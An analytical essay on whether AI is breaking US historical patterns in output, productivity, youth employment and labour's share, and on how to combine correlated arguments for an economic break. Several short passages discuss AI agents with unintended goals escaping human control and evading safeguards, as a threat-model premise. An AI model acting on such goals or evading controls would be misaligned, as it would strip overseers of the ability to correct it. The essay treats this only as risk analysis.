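US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026), or 1.1 per cent over the three months. Single quarters are a poor guide, since the annual rate was 0.1 per cent at the start of 2025, 4 per cent in the next quarter and 0.2 per cent at the end of that year. Over the twelve months to the third quarter of 2026, output of non-farm businesses rose 2.6 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

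AI can raise these figures before anyone uses it productively, because building a data centre counts as output. According to the government's first estimate for the quarter, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, software investment at 9.6 per cent and research and development at 7.5 per cent.

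Much of that equipment comes from abroad. If an American company imports a server for $1 million, statisticians add the sum to investment and then subtract it as an import, because the server was not made in the United States. In *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, a Chinese wire report on the revised figures, Niu (2026) puts growth in business investment at 16.1 per cent. Niu also notes that trade took 3.2 percentage points off growth in total output, partly because American companies buy so many chips and servers from Asia and Mexico. Counting the investment but not the imports greatly overstates what the building boom adds to output.

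Spending on data centres also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If it made up 2 per cent of output and rose by half in a year, it would add one percentage point to growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stayed at the new level, it would add nothing to growth the following year.

Side effects make the contribution harder to calculate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that data centres crowded out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates and points out that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. In the other direction, Niu says that richer households, made wealthier by earlier gains in share prices, are driving consumer spending. Some of those gains reflect hopes for AI.

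The US growth rate depends on how statisticians measure software. They first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent, then raised it to 4.3 per cent. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) explains that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new price data. When software turns out to be cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending counts as more software. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from this correction rather than from a change in the economy.

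### Comparing the boom with railways and telecoms

Investment booms on this scale have happened before. Railway building took up roughly 7 per cent of Britain's national income at its peak in 1847, and investment by American telecoms companies peaked at a little over 1 per cent of output in 2000. US output is now about $33 trillion a year, so a boom as large relative to output as the telecoms one would cost about $400 billion a year, and one as large as Britain's railway boom about $2.3 trillion.

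The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so any estimate of AI investment is rough. The largest cloud companies together invest several hundred billion dollars a year, though some of that goes abroad and some isn't for AI. Relative to the economy, the AI boom is probably at least as large as the telecoms boom and much smaller than the railway boom. Less of the spending goes into lasting assets, because data centres have to replace their chips within several years, whereas Victorian railway lines carried trains for generations.

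The size of the boom is better evidence of what investors expect than of what AI will do. Both earlier booms ended with heavy losses for shareholders but left networks that people kept using. American growth stayed near its old trend after the telecoms boom, so heavy investment alone is no sign that the trend is about to break.

### Output per hour

If AI makes people more productive, output per hour of work should rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its first estimate, published as *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1 per cent. Growth over the quarter alone looks faster, at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020.

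| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

This is a clear improvement on the 2010s, but it is ordinary over the longer record. The best case for a recent pick-up is Batten's calculation, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, that productivity grew by 2.7 per cent a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. But growth didn't rise steadily as more people took up AI. CME Group puts it at 2.0 per cent in 2023, 3.0 in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025, all before later revisions.

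During the computer and internet boom, from about 1995 to 2005, American productivity grew by close to 3 per cent a year. Growth then fell back to the slow pace of the 2010s. Even a decade of 3 per cent growth would therefore be consistent with AI being a technology like computers and the internet.

According to survey data, people were using generative AI in about 6 per cent of working hours by mid-2026. If it made those hours 30 per cent more productive, which is a guess, output per hour would be about 1.8 per cent higher than without AI. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that comes to half a percentage point a year. This could explain much of why productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, but productivity growth usually changes by more than that from one year to the next. Agents that work unattended could increase the effect without increasing the hours in which people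 use AI.

Output per hour at non-financial corporations rose by 5.0 per cent over the year, which would be remarkable if it lasted. However, statisticians calculate that measure from corporate incomes, including profits, which surged in 2026. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019. During electrification in the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth sped up in almost every major manufacturing industry. One would expect AI to help offices first, so weak productivity growth in manufacturing isn't evidence that AI has failed, but there is no sign yet of a surge across the whole economy.

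Hours of work rose by 0.2 per cent over the year while output grew by 2.6 per cent. Hours may have grown slowly because firms need fewer workers, or because there are fewer people to hire. Rising unemployment would point to the first explanation. Niu reports that layoffs are so far historically low and hiring is modest.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by three Stanford University economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They use records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate, and compare employment across these groups for workers of different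 ages.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19 per cent of young people's jobs in the exposed ones. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

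The first version of the study, released in August 2025, estimated the relative decline at 13 per cent, using a method that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure the economists now prefer, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Autor and colleagues found a similar split between automation and augmentation in a century of patents.

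*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is best at using knowledge that someone has already written down. New graduates have a lot of this knowledge but little of the kind that comes with practice.

They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and there are several reasons for doubt:

- Some exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.
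- The gap shrinks when the economists compare occupations that require similar education. A weak market for graduates in general could produce the same pattern. But graduates may be struggling precisely because AI can do what they learned, in which case this comparison removes part of the effect it is meant to test.
- The gap is smaller in national surveys. ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations to represent the whole country.
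- A firm that stops hiring for its own reasons can make its typical occupations look like victims of AI. Estimates that allow for this still point the same way, but after corrections to the data they depend more on the exact method.

Timing is another problem. Young workers began to fall behind older ones in early 2023, but that September only 3.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Large firms may have started earlier, or cut hiring in anticipation, but AI seems unlikely to have caused much of the early gap.

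The later widening of the gap is more consistent with an effect of AI. It continued long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations or allow for remote work. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline wasn't just the end of a pandemic hiring spree. It also isn't obvious why interest rates or remote work would hurt only young workers, and only in jobs where AI does the task itself. AI probably caused part of the gap, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

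### Why other studies find little effect

The same payroll data show no general loss of jobs. Total employment at the sampled firms rose by about 6 per cent from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, sees "relatively little displacement" so far, but also signs that AI is replacing younger workers in some sectors.

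Several studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite reach similar conclusions using other methods. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of American occupations was changing about as fast as it did when computers and the internet spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and found no significant effect on their pay or hours. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment had grown in American sectors more exposed to AI.

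In Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms.

These findings can all be right because they cover different people and quantities. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 3 per cent of all employees, a 19 per cent shortfall among them is less than 0.6 per cent of total employment. That would be almost impossible to see in the total over a period when employment grew by 6 per cent. Young people who couldn't get one kind of job may also have taken another.

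The Danish study followed people who already had jobs. Their pay and hours could stay the same even if firms responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners, so the study could miss that effect. A comparison of whole sectors can also miss it if firms hire fewer new graduates but more people with experience.

The survey is strong evidence against a large general effect but weak evidence against a small or concentrated one. Executives can report only the effects they notice. Few managers could detect a 1 per cent gain in productivity without a careful trial, and an executive whose firm leaves four of its twenty graduate positions unfilled might blame a weak market. Even if every answer is accurate, large effects at one firm in ten could matter for the people who usually start their careers there.

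### Employee pay below half of national income

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total that workers, companies and property owners earn from production. The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

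According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compensation per hour rose by 0.7 per cent over the year after inflation. Output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent, so most of the productivity gain did not go to workers.

The bureau's own measure of labour's share covers non-farm businesses and also counts some of self-employed people's earnings. It stood at 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until 2001, when it began to fall, according to a speech by Barr described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The decline began 21 years before ChatGPT, and *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) attributes it to earlier automation, globalisation and weaker unions.

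US workers' share of income has fallen steeply in recent years, however. Al-Eqtisadiah's *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* (2026), an article in a Saudi business newspaper, reports an average of about 55.6 per cent for this decade and 53.6 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. The old trend alone might not explain a further drop of almost a percentage point in six months.

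Most of the recent change appears to come from profits. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that profits grew 23 per cent in a year when the economy grew 6 per cent before adjusting for inflation. These figures imply that profits rose from about 11.5 to 13.4 per cent of output that year.

AI could have contributed to this without replacing any workers. When a cloud company buys chips, the seller records its profit immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years, so total profits rise during a building boom. Growth in companies with few employees also lowers labour's share. If firms that pay 15 per cent of their income to workers grew from 1 to 2 per cent of the economy, the national share would fall by about 0.4 percentage points, even if no firm changed how it divided its income. Some causes are unrelated to AI. For example, fighting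 with Iran has pushed up energy prices, which probably raised energy producers' profits.

To show that AI was reducing labour's share of income by replacing workers, economists would have to find the fall within firms that use AI, rather than in the growth of firms that sell it. Labour's share would have to fall more at firms that use AI than at similar firms that use little of it, and only after they adopted it. Spending on wages at the firms that adopted AI should fall most for the tasks that AI took over. A similar pattern in other countries would help to rule out causes specific to the United States. Economists can't get any of this evidence from the national labour share, whether it is above or below 50 per cent.

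### What would count as a break

The thresholds in the last column are judgements, each set well outside what earlier technologies or ordinary recessions have produced. For example, labour's share has fallen by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year since 2001, and would have to fall by about 1.5 points a year to reach 45 per cent by 2031.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Historical comparison | Value that would count as a break |
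|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026; 2.6% over the year for businesses outside farming | About 2% a year per person since 1870 | Above 6% a year for three years, other than in recovery from a slump |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.4% over the year | 2.2% a year since 1947; close to 3% from 1995 to 2005 | Above 4% a year for five years |
| AI investment | Probably more than 1% of output | Telecoms, a little over 1%; British railways, about 7% | None, since investment measures expectations |
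| Total employment | Up about 6% in ADP's sample since November 2022 | Employment recovered after earlier automation | Unemployment above 10% while output keeps growing |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 19% below less exposed peers | 15% in July 2025 | A similar gap among experienced workers, confirmed in national surveys |
| Labour's share of business output | 52.7% | 60 to 65% until 2001 | Below 45% by 2031, with the largest falls at firms that use AI most |

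## Are these separate reasons to distrust the historical record?

American statistics so far fit both a slow change and a coming break, so the case for a break still rests mostly on arguments. There are five proposed mechanisms, but the arguments for them can all fail together if they share a doubtful premise. Their number is a good reason to believe that at least one is right only if the arguments are *independent*, meaning that learning that one fails would leave the others as strong as before.

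### What each mechanism needs

| Premise | Copied workers | Automated invention | AI that improves AI | Full replacement of labour | Own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does skilled work with little supervision | Yes | Yes, in research | Yes, in AI research | Yes, in every job | Partly |
| It costs less than a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ideas don't get harder to find too quickly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
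| Robots can do physical work | Partly | Partly | Not for software | Yes | No |
| Training produces goals nobody intended | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Human controls fail | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first four mechanisms all need AI that does skilled human work cheaply. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their three arguments for explosive growth (faster research, a larger workforce and a one-time jump in output) share this requirement. All three treat AI as a substitute for labour that can be bought with money. If agents kept needing an hour of human checking for every hour of work, all four mechanisms would be weaker.

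They would not all be weakened equally, because they need different amounts of skilled work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey in which the median expert expected high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but full automation of labour only by 2116. The second milestone also requires businesses to use the machines. A survey one year earlier gave 2060 and 2164, so neither date is firm, and both surveys predate the advances of 2026. Still, the 69-year gap suggests that many experts find very capable AI much easier to believe in than an economy without human workers. Someone can therefore accept that AI will automate research but doubt that it will fully replace labour.

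An AI that sets its own goals mostly threatens a different pattern, that people control their technology. An agent could escape control even if it cost more than a person and the economy was growing normally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects something like this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his main forecast, in which the economy grows by 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

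This mechanism is partly linked to the others. Planning over many steps helps an agent both do a job and evade a safeguard, and cheap agents would be more numerous. But problems with controlling agents can weaken the case for faster growth, since firms that don't trust their agents will keep people in charge of them.

### The cost of double counting

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5 per cent probability of a break in growth (odds of 1 to 19) and then hears three arguments, each of which would triple the odds on its own.

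| How the arguments are related | Final odds | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| Overlapping, so that the second and third each raise the odds by only half | 6.75 to 19 | 26% |
| One premise stated three times | 3 to 19 | 14% |

A forecaster who counts one premise as three separate arguments will think a break from historical patterns is more likely than not, when the probability should be about one in seven.

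The same mistake can affect a list of mechanisms. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming able to do skilled work cheaply, and that each of the first four mechanisms would then have a 50 per cent chance of breaking the growth pattern. Each has a 25 per cent chance overall. Treating them as independent gives a 68 per cent chance that at least one breaks the pattern. The correct figure is 47 per cent, and adding more mechanisms that depend on the same ability could never raise it above 50 per cent.

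In this example, learning that one mechanism had failed would lower the chance of each of the others from one in four to one in six, because the failure would be some evidence against the shared premise. The effect on the other mechanisms also depends on why the first one failed. Companies could still hire cheap AI workers if automated invention disappointed because ideas got harder to find. But if the cause was that AI could not tell a good research question from a bad one, there would be reason to doubt it could do many other jobs.

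Good news about AI can also be counted more than once. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support several mechanisms because they make the shared premise more likely. A forecaster should raise the probability of that premise once, not raise the probability of a break separately for each mechanism.

### The objections overlap too

Critics, like enthusiasts, can double count by treating related arguments as independent. Nine independent objections, each with a 7.5 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth, would reduce its probability to about 50 per cent. If the objections all succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 92.5 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their objections are probably correlated, and they allow for this in their estimate of roughly even odds. They consider anything below 20 per cent unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks.

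Three of the nine objections have almost the same effect, because laws, distrust of AI and a preference for human service would each keep some tasks for people. How much this limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other tasks can replace the ones people keep. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and could move freely into them, unlimited output from the rest would raise total output 8-fold with an elasticity of one third, but 128-fold with an elasticity of about 0.7. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would reach the first limit in about eight years and the second in more than eighteen. Evidence for a high elasticity would therefore weaken all three objections.

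Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that an even more basic unknown is how much many intelligent machines could achieve by working together on a problem for a long time. If the machines could achieve a lot, they would probably find ways around several bottlenecks. If not, investors would have less reason to pay for automation, and governments would give up less by restricting it.

Slow tasks weaken all four mechanisms that depend on cheap skilled work, but the bottlenecks are only partly related. For example, knowing that chips are scarce doesn't help much in predicting how hard it is to rewire a house.

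Slow adoption affects fewer of the mechanisms. It delays the effects of AI workers and new inventions on the wider economy, but it has little effect on research inside an AI company and gives no protection against an agent that escapes from one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, at the end of a long chain of causes, which gives society many chances to intervene. The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that a self-improvement loop would begin within two to ten years and produce systems able to overcome such limits. A weak loop would undermine most of the AI Futures Project's case, while AI that could get around outside limits would undermine most of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

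Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes the growth arguments together. It argues that explosive growth follows trivially once a model lets investment buy unlimited substitutes for workers, and that returns in one industry may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria might become more productive as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers instead, and ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers. AI workers that could do any job could switch to making hamburgers, so changing tastes alone wouldn't stop growth. The point about ideas is harder to answer, because research spread across a growing number of industries might add less to overall productivity than a single total suggests.

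### Mechanisms that add, multiply or form a chain

Even after allowing for shared premises, a forecaster has to know how the mechanisms combine. If four independent claims each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of a break is 94 per cent when any one of them would be enough, and 6 per cent when all four are needed.

Some of these mechanisms are separate reasons, because any one of them would be enough to break the historical pattern. Very cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth without new ideas, and automated research might produce it even if AI workers cost more. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to AI that outperforms large organisations: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. AI developers can pursue several of these at once, so failure on one route need not stop progress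 on the others.

Other mechanisms *multiply*, because each makes the next more powerful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold and the efficiency of AI methods 3-fold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to 10. If AIs doing research doubled the efficiency factor to 6, the yearly increase would be about 22-fold, and after three years effective computing power would be eight times what it would have been without their help. Copied workers and AI that improves AI reinforce each other, since more efficient methods let the same chips run more copies.

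Two mechanisms can also cross a threshold together that neither crosses alone. For example, growth accelerates when $\beta + \lambda/\phi$ exceeds 1. Automating research alone gives only 0.62. If AI workers instead raise $\beta$, the return to purchased inputs, to 0.7 while people still do all the research, the sum is only 0.7, because money can't buy more researchers. With AI in both roles, the sum is 0.7 + 0.32, or 1.02. In this case, treating the mechanisms as separate would make a break look less likely than it is.

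A *chain* of mechanisms works only if every step happens. For self-improving AI to transform the economy, AI research has to accelerate, the gains have to extend beyond tasks that a program can check, firms have to adopt the new systems, and the remaining slow tasks have to stop limiting growth. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, the whole chain has a 24 per cent chance. Each added step lowers that chance, though the extra detail may make the story more convincing.

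Each later probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. If very capable AI would make each of the last three steps 85 per cent likely, the whole chain has a 43 per cent chance. The AI Futures Project in effect argues for this dependence when it says that more capable AI could help persuade governments to remove obstacles.

### Why a list of novelties proves little

Every major technology did something that no earlier one could. Electricity carried power along a wire, the aeroplane took passengers across oceans in hours, and the computer followed any instructions its owner could write down. Suppose ten such technologies had five unprecedented features each. If each feature had even a 10 per cent chance of raising long-run American growth, the chance that none of the fifty would raise it would be about 1 in 200. Novelty alone must therefore be a weak reason to expect a break,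 and five such reasons together are still weak.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept this argument for technologies in general. Fusion power, for example, would be new and valuable, but they don't expect it to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI because, on their theory, it would remove what has kept growth steady, and one novelty that does this is better evidence of a break from the historical record than many that don't.

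The record also looks less uniform when growth is measured in absolute amounts instead of percentages. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year. By this measure, American productivity growth had one lasting increase in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. Growth in British income per person had two between 1600 and 1914, one in the late seventeenth century and one around 1830. A few technologies may therefore have raised the pace of progress while most did not. But the increases were modest and give little support to forecasts of 30 per cent growth.

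An appeal to novelty also becomes impossible to test if its proponents answer every unfavourable comparison by imagining a still more capable AI, because no historical case could then count against it. The argument is useful only if they name an ability, such as working without supervision, and say what would show that AI lacks it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on analogy and causes

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog they shared whether history was a useful guide to advanced AI. Both expected AI to have enormous effects. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described history as a series of abrupt jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, another jump was perhaps overdue, and the economy would then double every one to four weeks or so. Even monthly doubling would multiply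 output about 4,000-fold in a year. A base rate can therefore predict a far larger break than most arguments about mechanisms do.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, objected to extending a pattern without asking what had caused it. He distinguished three situations:

- When people understand every part of a system precisely, they can calculate a result that has never occurred before, such as the path of the first Moon rocket.
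- When a case closely resembles many earlier ones, past results beat detailed reasoning. This is the *outside view*.
- When the underlying causes have changed, neither method works well. The best one can do is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions without numbers.

Homework belongs in the second group. Yudkowsky's later post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they usually finished, they correctly said one day before the deadline.

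Yudkowsky put AI in the third group. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled steadily for decades, but human engineers had produced every doubling. If minds running a million times faster replaced the engineers, progress ought to speed up, though he declined to say by how much.

Hanson replied that every comparison keeps some features and ignores others, and that which ones to keep depends on the question. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours, which matters to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a toolbox. He preferred concepts from the economics of growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson added that he had also tried to explain the jumps by their causes. He was not very confident in the pattern either, and put the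 chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky later called the exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". One person compares AI to farming, another to the origin of life, and a third to failed prophecies of a new world, and each gets a different forecast. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that "there's an unlimited number of possible analogies and reference classes". This is a serious problem when the class contains only four events spread over 600 million years, but much less so for essays, where nobody disputes which earlier essays count.

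Yudkowsky was right that a trend is unreliable once its cause is gone. But reasoning about causes can also go wrong. In 2008 the two men mainly discussed AI that programmers would write by hand and AI copied from human brains, whereas today's systems learned from enormous amounts of data. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes a more recent test, a detailed prediction of the years to 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call his account of the technology "eerily accurate", but say he mostly got even the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has acknowledged. This is only one forecaster, but the result suggests more caution about the later steps of a causal argument than about the first.

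Kokotajlo has also criticised how people use the term "outside view". In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he reports that some people who use the term have a reference class and data, while others only mean that a claim sounds strange. He also rejects the habit of making an inside-view estimate and an outside-view estimate and averaging them by intuition, which he says results from forecasting tournaments do not support.

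Historical and causal forecasts aren't fully independent either, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hanson needed a theory of growth to decide that farming and industry belonged in one class, and the equations that predict explosive growth use a value, 0.32, that economists estimated from American history. If that value is wrong, it distorts the causal forecast however carefully someone has reasoned about AI.

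### Turning partial belief into a forecast

A forecaster who half believes in a mechanism should describe the world with and without a break and give each a probability, rather than forecast half of the mechanism's effect. The shared premise then enters the calculation only once. For example, a one-in-three chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all work, times Davidson's 30 per cent chance of explosive growth if it does, gives a break a probability of 10 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of such AI, times Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth, gives 40 per cent. Both growth estimates cover the whole century, so the probabilities should be lower for any particular decade.

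*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses a growth rate of 2.07 per cent a year for a world economy that follows its historical trend, and 30 per cent for an intelligence explosion. The table mixes the two rates. It starts with output of 100 and assumes that any break from the trend begins immediately and continues without interruption.

| | 10% weight on a break | 40% weight on a break |
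|---|---|---|
| Mean growth in the first year | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Median output after 10 years | 123 | 123 |
| Mean output after 10 years | 248 | 625 |
| Median output after 20 years | 151 | 151 |
| Mean output after 20 years | 2,036 | 7,692 |

The economy is as likely to end up above the median outcome as below it. As long as the break has less than a 50 per cent chance, the median is the historical trend. The mean also depends on the size of each outcome, so a small chance of an enormous economy raises it a great deal. After ten years, output would be 1,379 with a break and 123 without one, so a break with a 10 per cent chance would account for more than half of the mean.

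Two forecasters can therefore publish the same median even if one thinks a break is four times as likely as the other does. The median also changes abruptly in this simple mixture, from 123 at a weight of 49 per cent to 1,379 at 51 per cent.

The mean can also mislead. Mean first-year growth is 4.9 per cent, a rate that occurs in neither world, and compounding it for ten years gives output of about 161, far below the true mean of 248. Genewein and colleagues warn that neither the mean nor the median may be very useful for decisions when growth could be this fast. A company choosing a factory site may care mainly about the most likely outcome, while a government preparing for mass unemployment needs to know the probability of the extreme one.

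Including a moderate break makes the forecast more realistic. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the historical trend continues, a 30 per cent chance of growth at 6 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth. Median output after ten years is still 123, and the mean is 265. The explosive case still contributes just over half of that mean.
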